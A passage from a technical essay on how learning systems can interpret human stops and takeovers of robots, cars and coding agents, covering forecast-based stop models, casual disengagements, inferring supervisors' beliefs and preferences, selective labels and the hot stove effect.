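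Only some of the excluded takeovers come from a forecast of bad behavior. A driver who brakes for a red light that the system cannot handle expects the car to run it. A driver who takes over to exit the highway rightly expects the car to stay in its lane, and has no complaint about how it drives, but wants to go somewhere else. A learner that compared staying in the lane with standing still would wrongly conclude that this driver would rather stop on that stretch of road than keep driving along it.

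To cover such takeovers, the forecast formula needs a second forecast, $G$, for what the supervisor expects to happen after the stop:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{stop} \mid r, F, G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim G}[r(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim F}[r(\xi)]\big)\big)}.$$

For the driver leaving the highway, $G$ contains the exit and $F$ contains the road ahead. If the reward function includes the destination, the takeover makes sense without any bad driving. When $G$ contains only standing still, the formula is the same as before.

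What the supervisor does after taking over is some evidence about $G$, though people do not always achieve what they intended. In the Q-OIL study, the arm ended farther from success than it started in 30% of the stretches that people controlled.

Among the takeovers they kept, Wang and Zhou examined whether drivers step in when the car behaves differently from a human driver. They measured *looming*, the speed at which a car approaches the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. Closing a 50-meter gap at 5 meters per second gives a looming of 0.1 per second. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 stretches of driving just after a takeover. They then simulated one second at a time with this model, starting from the assisted car's actual position and speed, with the vehicle ahead moving as recorded. If the real car ended the second with more looming than the simulated one, the difference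 was its *excess looming*.

The main analysis covered 1,887 episodes of closing in, of which 308 ended in a takeover within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second by about 20%, after accounting for speed and the looming itself. In the example above, 0.01 is the difference between closing at 5 meters per second and at 4.5. But the measure added little to prediction. Given one interval with a takeover and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the interval with the takeover 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a model that left out excess looming.

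This link has two possible explanations. Drivers may dislike a car that drives differently from how they would, regardless of the outcome. Or they may take the lack of braking as a sign that the car has not registered the vehicle ahead and will not slow down, in which case the difference matters because it changes their forecast. That worry is plausible, since in 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing that reviewers examined, the recorded data omitted a vehicle clearly visible in the video, included it late or did not match it. These records do not show what the factory systems had detected.

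The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it measures only differences in the dangerous direction. If a car brakes earlier than a person would, its excess is recorded as zero. If drivers also took over from overly cautious cars when they expected no delay or other harm, that would support the explanation that they dislike the difference itself. Wang and Zhou also caution that their model summarizes many drivers and does not measure what any one driver expected. The model describes people who had just taken over, and they may brake harder than they would have on a calm drive.

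In Hans and Adamy's *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a safety driver sat in a car that another person steered remotely, and the remote driver announced each maneuver in advance. The safety driver took over if the remote driver departed from the announcement, broke a traffic rule or created danger. A departure need not be dangerous, but it leaves the safety driver without a reliable forecast. If the remote driver announces a left turn and drifts right, $F$ has to cover many more possibilities, some of them collisions. Given how low the break-even probability can be, that may be enough to justify stepping in. Hans and Adamy sorted 183 takeovers by driving error, such as braking too late for a sign, so their data do not show which takeovers followed a departure from the announcement.

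### Casual stops

Sometimes a safety driver takes over for no reason that has to do with the driving, perhaps to drive for a while. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, call these casual disengagements and try to keep them out of a robotaxi's training data. Their method looks for something unusual that another road user did before the stop:

1. Take the recording of the seconds before the stop, with the position of every object around the car.
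2. For each object, work backward from the stop to the start of the recording, half a second at a time.
3. At each point, use a model of what the driving policy encountered in training to generate 1,000 positions that the object might reach one second later.
4. Compare these with where the object really went. If the model gives that position a probability below 0.01%, the behavior counts as unfamiliar to the policy.
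5. Treat the first unfamiliar behavior as the start of the reason for the stop. If no object did anything unfamiliar, classify the stop as casual and discard it.

In one case, a pedestrian who would normally have yielded sped up instead, and the method traced the stop to that moment. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy starting from the moments the method identified, and it passed 82% of tests with crossing pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 55% for a policy trained by replaying the recordings directly.

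Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on 2,400 moments from normal driving when nobody had stopped the car, assuming that a stop at any of them would have been casual. The method classified 2,221 of them (92.5%) as casual, and 99.7% when it ignored objects more than 20 meters away. This shows that the method seldom finds a reason to stop in ordinary traffic, but not how often it dismisses a stop that had a good reason. Zhou and colleagues do not report that rate.

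A driver may intervene because a policy handles a familiar situation badly, for example by routinely following too closely, even when no other road user does anything strange. The reason may also be something other than a moving object. In a further test, a simulated driver stopped for garbage in the road that the policy had not detected. The method found no policy-related reason in 94.7% of cases, as intended, because the perception system was at fault. The driver still had a serious reason to stop.

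The main problem for the forecast reading is that the method measures what was unfamiliar to the policy, not what the driver expected. Suppose a driver brakes because they wrongly think a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The pedestrian stays on the sidewalk, as most do, so the method finds nothing unusual and discards the stop as casual. But the driver's forecast caused the stop, and the stop is evidence of what the driver wanted to avoid. Discarding it keeps the policy from learning to treat pedestrians on sidewalks as a danger, but it also loses that evidence.

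The forecast formula does not account well for truly casual stops. It allows for mistaken stops but makes them rarer the better continuing looks, whereas a driver who feels like driving may take over at any time. With $\beta$ at 5, the supervisor in the vase example who was sure of a safe pass would stop the robot by mistake about once in 22,000 passes. If people also stop it casually once in 1,000 passes, casual stops outnumber mistaken ones by about 22 to one. A learner that ignored the possibility of casual stops would treat nearly every such stop as strong evidence of fear or dislike.

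The remedy is to add a constant rate of casual stops, $c$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{stop}) = c + (1-c)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{stop} \mid r, F, G).$$

Each stop is somewhat weaker evidence of a breakage if the supervisor also stops some trips casually, without forecasting one. For the more accurate of the two supervisors who watched the robot pass a shelf, a stop raised the estimated chance of a breakage from 10% to 50%. If that supervisor also stops 5% of all trips casually, a stop raises it to only 41%.

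### Software agents and changed goals

Users interrupt coding agents fairly often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of the company's coding agent Claude Code, found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found an interruption rate of 4.5% in almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to log, most of them also with Claude Code. Users objected to the agent's work in their next message far more often, in 45.7% of turns.

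New users have less need to interrupt the agent because they mostly approve each action before it happens. They let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. The higher rate of interruption among experienced users therefore does not mean that the agent serves them worse.

Anthropic also had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons account for 68% of them, and some fit the forecast formula better than others.

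| Reason for interrupting | Share | Fit with the forecast formula |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Fits if the user expects the agent to continue without them |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Fits if the user expects this to continue |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | Fits if the reward function counts wasted time and money |
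| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | Fits if $G$ includes the user's own work |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Fits if the reward function can change |

The last three rows account for 19% of all interruptions, and in these cases the agent may not have done anything wrong. A learner that treated these interruptions as complaints might conclude, for example, that a user who likes to run the tests personally does not want any tests.

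Developers cite both past and expected behavior as reasons for intervening. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who could choose several reasons. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% had intervened because it changed more than they had asked. Smaller shares had acted on a forecast of harm, stopping an agent that was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

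In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture when 20 people completed 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop. Some stopped it before it had made any mistake in that attempt, because it had failed at the same task earlier, which supports the forecast reading. Others realized only while watching that they had a preference, such as for a particular brand of toothpaste. One group of participants hardly ever intervened, so a learner should not readily treat their silence as approval.

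Changed goals are harder for a learner. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well web agents cope when a user adds a requirement, corrects the request or withdraws part of it midway. When the user had corrected the request, most agents almost never achieved the final goal without receiving the correction. The strongest model achieved it in more than half of the tasks after receiving the correction. A user who stops an agent because their goal has changed may therefore have correctly forecast that the agent would do what they originally asked, which is no longer what they want.

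A language model wrote those interruptions, so they don't show how often people change their minds. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, users redirected the goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the final code, and in 8.0% of the other sessions. A new goal is hard to distinguish from one that the user had not spelled out, though. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went.

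The forecast formula can account for a changed goal if the learner lets the reward function vary over time. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Miami, watches it compare fares for ten minutes, and then stops it because the meeting has moved to Tampa. A learner that assumes a fixed reward function has to explain both the ten minutes of apparent approval and the stop with the same preferences, so it may infer that the user dislikes the fares or the airline. If it allows a small chance at every step that the goal has changed, it can keep what it learned about the user's flight preferences and treat the stop as evidence only about what the user wants now.

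## Working out what the supervisor expected

To calculate the probability of a stop, the forecast formula needs both the supervisor's reward function and their forecast. A learner has to work backward from the stop, usually without knowing either. In the vase example, a safe pass is worth 2 points and halting is worth 0. A supervisor who loses 10 points if the vase breaks, and thinks this 60% likely, presses stop 93% of the time. So does a supervisor who loses only 6 points but thinks a breakage 90% likely, and so does one who loses 22 points and thinks it 30% likely, because going on looks equally bad to all three:

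$$0.1\times 2-0.9\times 6 \;=\; 0.4\times 2-0.6\times 10 \;=\; 0.7\times 2-0.3\times 22 \;=\; -5.2.$$

In general, a breakage cost of $c$ fits the same stops if the forecast is $p = 7.2/(2+c)$. More stops of the same kind do not help separate the cost from the forecast. A thousand passes would measure the 93% very precisely, but every pair of $c$ and $p$ on this curve would still predict it.

The difference matters when the agent acts on what it has learned. If it actually breaks the vase on 20% of passes, it should go ahead for the supervisor who loses 6 points and halt for the other two. To find out which supervisor it has, the agent needs either another source of information about the supervisor's preferences or forecast, or data that constrain both.

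### Inferring expectations from known preferences

Some studies of trust between people and robots avoid the ambiguity by telling participants what each outcome is worth. The remaining unknown is how likely a participant thinks the robot is to succeed.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table together with a robot arm. The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the participant could let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves, which was worth 0 points. The model assumes that the participant lets the robot continue with probability

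$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F)\big)},$$

where $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the payoffs for success and failure, and $b$ is the participant's belief that the robot will succeed. This is the forecast formula with two possible futures and $\beta$ set to 1, written for the choice not to stop.

With the payoffs fixed, an intervention becomes evidence about $b$. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that a participant gives the robot a 90% chance of success or a 50% chance. How much an intervention reveals depends on the object:

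| Object | Payoff if the robot succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Probability, after an intervention, that the participant expected only a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 57% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 79% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 87% |

Dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty, so even a participant who doubts the robot has no good reason to step in, and the model treats an intervention there mostly as a mistake. Stepping in to save the glass makes sense for anyone who thinks the robot has less than a 75% chance of success.

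Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust in it after every step. They compared a version in which $b$ was fixed for each object with one in which it depended on the participant's current trust. The version with trust fitted better (log-likelihood −153.4, compared with −156.4), but the gain is small for a model with twice as many adjustable numbers per object.

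Their next experiment gives stronger evidence that expectations drive interventions. The robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary, and the two groups of participants differed only in the order in which they saw the robot handle the objects. For the first group, the robot began with the glass, which was worth the most. For the second, it used the trust model to plan ahead, and it began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, the second group intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can. Among 20 people who worked with a real arm, the second group intervened 71% less often on the glass and never on the can. By the time the robot reached for the glass, the second group had seen it succeed several times.

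Participants' preferences in this experiment were less certain than the payoff table suggests, because Chen and colleagues paid each participant a flat fee, however many points the team scored. Someone who hated to see a glass break would step in more often than the points justified, and the model would misclassify this as doubt about the robot.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used similar payoffs with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an intervention earned nothing, so intervening made sense when the chance of success seemed lower than 4 in 7. They model trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimate it from the supervisor's actions. For most participants, interventions were more likely when trust was low, especially when obstacles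 blocked the robot's way to the object. The estimates, based only on behavior, also agreed with the trust that participants reported.

However, the model labels every intervention a "faulty" experience, the same label it gives to a failure. Mangalindan and colleagues reason that the supervisor stepped in because they believed the robot would fail, but the supervisor never saw it fail, and it may have been about to succeed. Chen and colleagues recorded interventions and failures separately, and found that trust fell after failures but stayed level or dipped only slightly after interventions. A model that merges the two will misjudge how a stop affects the supervisor's next forecast.

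Trust also varies between people and from moment to moment. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a model of a supervisor's trust in a robot, for teams in which the supervisor occasionally takes over from the robot. OPTIMo learns separate parameters for each supervisor and updates its trust estimate in real time, using the robot's performance, the supervisor's takeovers and the supervisor's reports of gained or lost trust. It predicted trust more accurately than several earlier models.

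A supervisor's overall level of trust is only part of their forecast, because we can't tell from it whether they fear the robot will drop the plate, hit the vase or take too long. A person may also trust a robot with bottles but not with glasses, and Chen and colleagues list their use of a single trust value as a limitation.

### Inferring beliefs about how the world works

A supervisor who understands a robot's policy may know exactly which way it will steer and still misjudge how far it will slide on a wet floor. Their forecast is then wrong because they have a false belief about the world.

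Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred beliefs of this kind from the way people steer. Their method assumes that people choose actions that would work well if the world behaved as they believe it does. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that a person gives to reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. To that person, the action is worth

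$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the step, $V(s')$ is the value of what can follow from $s'$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The person picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets $T$ to the real physics and searches for $R$. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with a known $R$ and searched for $T$.

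Observing a person in one task is not enough to work out what they believe their actions do. If they are trying to reach a single target, the belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything they do. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because one set of beliefs has to account for the person's behavior in all of them.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a program replace each of the player's inputs with the action that would produce the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point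 scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The inferred beliefs were therefore useful, but the researchers had no independent record of what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation, that players may understand the physics perfectly but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to plan with.

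Reddy and colleagues tested in a simulated grid world whether a learner could use a user's beliefs to recover rewards. The simulated user had false beliefs, but the learner could still learn accurate rewards from the user's actions if it first inferred those beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. They connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical analysis of how hard it is to deduce both a person's preferences and their rationality from the same behavior.

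The two-stage approach could also work for stops. A learner could first observe a supervisor in tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, and estimate how that supervisor makes predictions. It could then use this estimate in tasks where the supervisor's preferences are unknown. But it would need a lot of data, because a supervisor only chooses whether to press a button, whereas a Lunar Lander player repeatedly chooses among six actions. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which suits people who have practiced a game better than supervisors who are still getting to know a robot.

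### Inferring preferences from known expectations

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that the learner knows what the supervisor expects, and work out how much it can then learn about the supervisor's preferences. Their work is theoretical and doesn't focus on stops, but its mathematics covers feedback in general, including stops.

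Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. They assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as a vase breaking, and give each feature $\omega$ a weight $R_\omega$. The true score of a trajectory $\xi$, and the score that a person gives after making an observation $o$, are then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

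Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly the feature is present in the trajectory, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes it to be present. The learner has access to both. It searches for weights that explain the person's feedback given what they believed, then uses those weights to score what the agent actually does.

For a stop, $\epsilon$ can stand for the amount of each feature the supervisor expects if the agent continues. Let $b$ be the weight of a broken vase and $d$ the weight of a safe delivery, and suppose the learner knows that $\beta$ is 0.5. If the supervisor stops 93% of the passes on which they forecast a 60% chance of a breakage, then $0.6b+0.4d=-5.2$, which many pairs of weights satisfy. If they also stop 69% of the passes on which they forecast a 30% chance, then $0.3b+0.7d=-1.6$. Only $b=-10$ and $d=2$ satisfy both equations. The theory assumes for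 simplicity that the person reports an exact score each time. With stops, each pass gives only a yes or a no, so the learner needs many passes with the same forecast to estimate one score.

Now add a weight $f$ for crossing a freshly mopped floor, and suppose that every pass crosses it. Raising $f$ by 1 and lowering both $b$ and $d$ by 1 leaves the value of every pass unchanged. The stops therefore cannot distinguish the two sets of weights, although they give different scores to a route that avoids the floor. Lang and Forré call the set of all such differences in score the *ambiguity*:

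$$\mathrm{Amb}=\Lambda\big(\ker(\mathcal{E})\cap\mathcal{V}\big).$$

The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains the weights that the learner's prior knowledge allows. The kernel $\ker(\mathcal{E})$ contains the changes in weights that would not affect the feedback, such as the one just described. The map $\Lambda$ converts these changes into differences in the true scores of trajectories.

The ambiguity disappears when every change that leaves the feedback the same also leaves the true scores the same. Lang and Forré call such a model *complete*. This holds whenever the learner can write the features of every possible trajectory as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person has at some point believed they were seeing. In the floor example, stops on a route that avoids the floor would supply the missing combination.

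The person's beliefs do not have to be correct. In one example, a reviewer scores several pieces of code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one. If no other piece contains a vulnerability, the scores carry no information about how much the reviewer minds vulnerabilities, and the learner may end up rewarding them. Adding a piece of code in which the reviewer notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still overlooks the other one.

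In practice, no learner knows a supervisor's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a weaker condition is enough. One model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true scores and feedback that the other allows. A complete model that covers the true one leads to the same correct scores. For instance, if a supervisor cares about breakages but not about which side of the robot they happen on, a model with separate features for left and right can cover the supervisor's. However, the learner may then need evidence about each side, because a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

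Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from large neural networks. One network would process everything the agent did, and a second would process only what the person saw. Ideally, the second would also miss whatever the person missed. To achieve this, developers might prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the same network. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

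### Learning both at once

MILE, the method that Korkmaz and Bıyık developed, tries to learn a person's preferred behavior and their expectations from the same interventions. It assumes that people have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. If a person would take action $a$ in state $s$, they intervene with probability

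$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the person's *mental model* of the robot, the probability they give to each action it might take next. $Q$ is the value of an action, and $c$ reflects the effort of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Using it makes this a *probit* model.

The formula resembles the forecast formula but extends only one robot action ahead. The same $Q$ also determines what the expert would do, so it is most naturally read as the value of an action if the expert acts from then on. $Q$ therefore largely fails to reflect stalled progress, like the measure of action quality in the Q-OIL study. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula uses only the current state and so does not capture how people follow events over time.

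MILE never has to learn $Q$ itself. It assumes that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q$, so a difference in value equals a difference in log probability under the person's own policy $\pi_h$:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s).$$

This leaves two unknowns, the person's policy and their mental model, and MILE trains a neural network for each. For robots with continuous movements, the training minimizes

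$$J=\tfrac12 J_1+\tfrac12 J_2.$$

$J_1$ measures how badly the two networks together predict whether the person intervenes at each step, including the many steps with no intervention. Training on $J_1$ adjusts both networks. $J_2$ measures how badly the policy network predicts the actions the person takes after intervening, and training on it adjusts only that network.

$J_2$ reduces the ambiguity considerably. The person's actions show what they wanted the robot to do, so the mental model can help explain why they stepped in when they did. If the person only stopped the robot without then acting themselves, only $J_1$ would remain, and errors in one network could compensate for errors in the other, as cost and forecast do in the vase example.

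To test how well MILE predicts interventions, Korkmaz and Bıyık had 10 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole in a box. Each participant first watched three attempts. They then supervised five attempts in one experiment and five rounds of two attempts in another, and could take over whenever they liked. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted the interventions better than always predicting no intervention, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

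This does not show that the learned mental model matched what the participants expected. The study measured only how well MILE predicted interventions, and different combinations of preferences and expectations can predict the same interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık also started the mental-model network from the three attempts the participants had watched, so it began as an approximation of the robot's actual behavior. They assume people have an accurate mental model of the robot and leave inaccurate ones to future research.

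The MILE simulations build in the same assumption. The simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, with a mental model trained on 100 runs of the actual robot. MILE did well in these simulations, which shows that the method works when people behave according to its assumptions. To check the mental model itself, researchers could pause the robot, ask participants what they expect it to do next, and compare their answers with the model's predictions.

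### Data that would separate preferences from forecasts

One way to separate the two unknowns is to change the stakes while keeping the forecast the same. Suppose the robot sometimes passes a cup of the same size as the vase, in the same place, and the learner knows that a broken cup costs the supervisor only 1 point. The three supervisors from the start of this section stop equally often for the vase, but not for the cup:

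| Cost of a broken vase | Forecast chance of a breakage | Probability of a stop for the vase | Probability of a stop for the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% | 48% |
| 22 | 30% | 93% | 37% |

The learner can infer the supervisor's forecast from stops for the cup, then use that forecast to infer how much the supervisor values the vase. If the forecast is 90%, the learner needs about 30 passes on average to favor 90% over 30% by odds of 20 to 1, and about 120 passes to favor it over 60% by the same odds. The comparison fails if the supervisor thinks the robot handles cups and vases differently. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a separate belief for each object.

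An agent can also choose tasks that help it work out what its supervisor expects. In one simulation, the robot was likely to drop the glass, and the highest-scoring strategy was to start with the can. If the person let it pick up the can, the robot could infer that they trusted it, and then decide what to do about the glass.

Learners can also ask supervisors how likely they think the robot is to break the vase on this pass. This is more useful than a trust questionnaire, which measures how much a person feels they can count on the robot overall. But when the forecast is low, small errors in it can greatly change the inferred penalty for breaking the vase. For a supervisor who stops 93% of passes, reporting 80% instead of 90% raises the inferred penalty from 6 to 7, while reporting 20% instead of 30% raises it from 22 to 34.

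Questions can also change what people expect. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that learns to put away dishes by showing a person two ways to do it and asking which they prefer. The robot has learned where to stack the dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. If one of the two examples also fails to stack the dishes, the person will wrongly conclude that the robot has not learned to stack. Similarly, asking whether the robot will break the vase could make a breakage seem more likely. A learner could check for this effect by asking at random times and seeing whether stops become more common after a question.

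It also helps to record where the supervisor stood, what their screen showed and which earlier runs they had watched. In the hospital corridor example, if the supervisor could not see the nurse's door, they probably did not stop the robot to protect the nurse.

Researchers can also vary what the supervisor sees. Suppose a screen shows that the robot's route clears the vase by a wide margin, and the supervisor believes it, so their forecast of a breakage falls to nearly zero. The planned-path reading then holds. Under that reading, a supervisor who worries only about the vase should stop the robot 27% of the time, and one who dislikes the route should stop it 82% of the time.

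## What goes unseen after a stop, and how it can be estimated

Once a supervisor acts on a forecast by pressing stop, nobody can check whether the forecast was right. If the supervisor stops a robot a meter short of a vase, the vase survives whether or not the robot would have broken it. Observers could have found out only if the supervisor had let the robot pass.

| | The supervisor lets the agent continue | The supervisor stops the agent |
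|---|---|---|
| Continuing would turn out well | Good outcome, visible | Unnecessary stop, outcome unseen |
| Continuing would turn out badly | Missed stop, visible | Needed stop, outcome unseen |

A *missed stop* is a failure to stop behavior that turned out badly, such as a robot breaking a vase. When a supervisor does stop the robot, the log shows it standing still next to an intact vase, whether or not the stop was needed. Someone reading the log can therefore count missed stops but not unnecessary ones.

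### Judges, lenders and supervisors

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes become known. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe it for bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A judge learns whether a defendant would come back to court only by releasing the defendant. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because judges picked them, partly on impressions that nobody wrote down.

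D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that a model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, a developer who wants to replace a supervisor with an automatic monitor can use the log to test the monitor where it is stricter than the supervisor, but not where it is more lenient.

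Lakkaraju and colleagues partly address this problem with a method they call *contraction*, which uses differences between judges. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. It then removes the defendants a model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Failures among the remaining defendants can be compared with failures among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar cases. For agents, a supervisor who rarely intervenes could serve as the lenient judge.

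Differences between supervisors also limit how bad the agent can be. Suppose two supervisors, Mia and Tom, watch the same robot for a long time, and chance decides who watches which pass. Out of every 100 passes each of them watches, the log shows:

| | Stops | Safe passes | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 25 | 73 | 2 |
| Tom | 20 | 68 | 12 |

Mia's passes imply that, if nobody ever stopped the robot, it would break something between 2% of the time (if all her stops were unnecessary) and 27% of the time (if they were all needed). Tom's imply a rate between 12% and 32%. Since both watched the same robot, the rate must lie between 12% and 27%. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such bounds are the best available without further assumptions about how the people decide.

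That leaves a wide range, but the log is enough to compare the two supervisors exactly. If $N$ is the unknown number of breakages per 100 unsupervised passes, Mia missed 2 of them, so $N-2$ of her 25 stops were needed and $27-N$ were unnecessary. By the same reasoning, Tom made $32-N$ unnecessary stops. Whatever $N$ is, Mia made five fewer unnecessary stops than Tom and missed ten fewer breakages. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general version of this result and use it to compare people who decide with and without AI advice.

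The comparison assumes that an unstopped pass turns out the same way whoever is watching. It would fail if the robot learned from Mia's stops during the trial, because Tom would then be supervising a robot whose behavior had changed since the start.

### The supervisor who never finds out

Supervisors also learn from what they see, so the missing outcomes affect their next forecast. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analyze this *hot stove effect*, in which a learner who repeats what has worked and avoids what has not becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

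Suppose a supervisor stops a robot arm at the start of a run whenever they estimate its failure rate at more than 30%. This threshold makes sense if a good run earns 3 points, a failed run loses 7 and a stop scores 0. The supervisor is about as confident in their first estimate as if it came from ten earlier runs.

- **Too pessimistic.** The supervisor starts at 40%, and the arm really fails 10% of the time. They stop every run, see no outcomes, and stay at 40%. Each stop seems to them to save 1 point on average, when it actually wastes 2.
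- **Too optimistic.** The supervisor starts at 20%, and the arm really fails 40% of the time. They let it run and watch it fail. Four failures in ten runs bring the estimate to 6 in 20, or 30%, and one more failure takes it over the threshold.

The pessimist needed only four good runs in a row to lower their estimate to 4 in 14, or 29%, which is below the 30% threshold for stopping. An arm this reliable has a 66% chance of producing them. The optimist starts stopping every run once their estimate passes 30%, so they never learn that the true rate is 40%. Stopping is still the right decision, because 40% is also above the threshold.

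A supervisor can get stuck without starting out pessimistic. Suppose one initially estimates a 20% failure rate for an arm that actually fails 10% of the time. If two of the first three runs fail, the estimate rises to 4 in 13, or 31%, and the supervisor stops the arm. Including other unlucky sequences, about 4% of these supervisors eventually stop the arm for good.

Real supervisors seldom stop everything, and Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias survives when a bad impression only reduces how often people try an option. In the example there, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two average more than 0 the learner draws ten more, and otherwise just one more. A good start then gets diluted by ten new observations and a bad one by a single observation, so the final average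 is −0.14 in expectation, and 59% of learners end up below zero. In general, with $k$ draws at first, then $h$ more after a good start and $l$ more after a bad one, the expected error is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error grows with $\sigma$, so erratic agents suffer more from it than steady ones, and it fades as observations accumulate.

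Updating by Bayes' rule only partly helps. Denrell proves that learners who do this are right on average across all the options they might face. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most learners still end up with estimates below the prior average, while a minority end up above it by a larger margin.

The experimental evidence for the effect is mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 42 students each chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, which is better on average. Students saw only the payoff of the button they had pressed. They chose the better button 48% of the time, and three of them tried it only once. An earlier experiment with the same payoffs had found 63%, which was interpreted as a sign that the effect is weak. People also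 tend to neglect rare outcomes, which here would make the better button more attractive and may have partly offset the effect. A supervisor who neglects rare outcomes would likewise be slow to notice an agent's occasional failures.

Experimenters can control for the hot stove effect by also showing people what the button they didn't press would have paid. Supervisors sometimes get this kind of information. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) distinguishes automation that people can judge only while using it, such as a photocopier's sorter, from automation they can judge even while ignoring it, such as an air traffic controller's radar. An agent that only recommends actions is like the radar, since the supervisor can reject a recommendation and still see whether it was good. A robot arm is more like the sorter, since a supervisor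 who stops it can't see how well it would have done.

Stopping partway through a run also leaves some evidence. A supervisor who waits until the robot is beside the vase has seen most of the approach. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian sees whether the pedestrian steps out, but not whether the car would have braked on its own.

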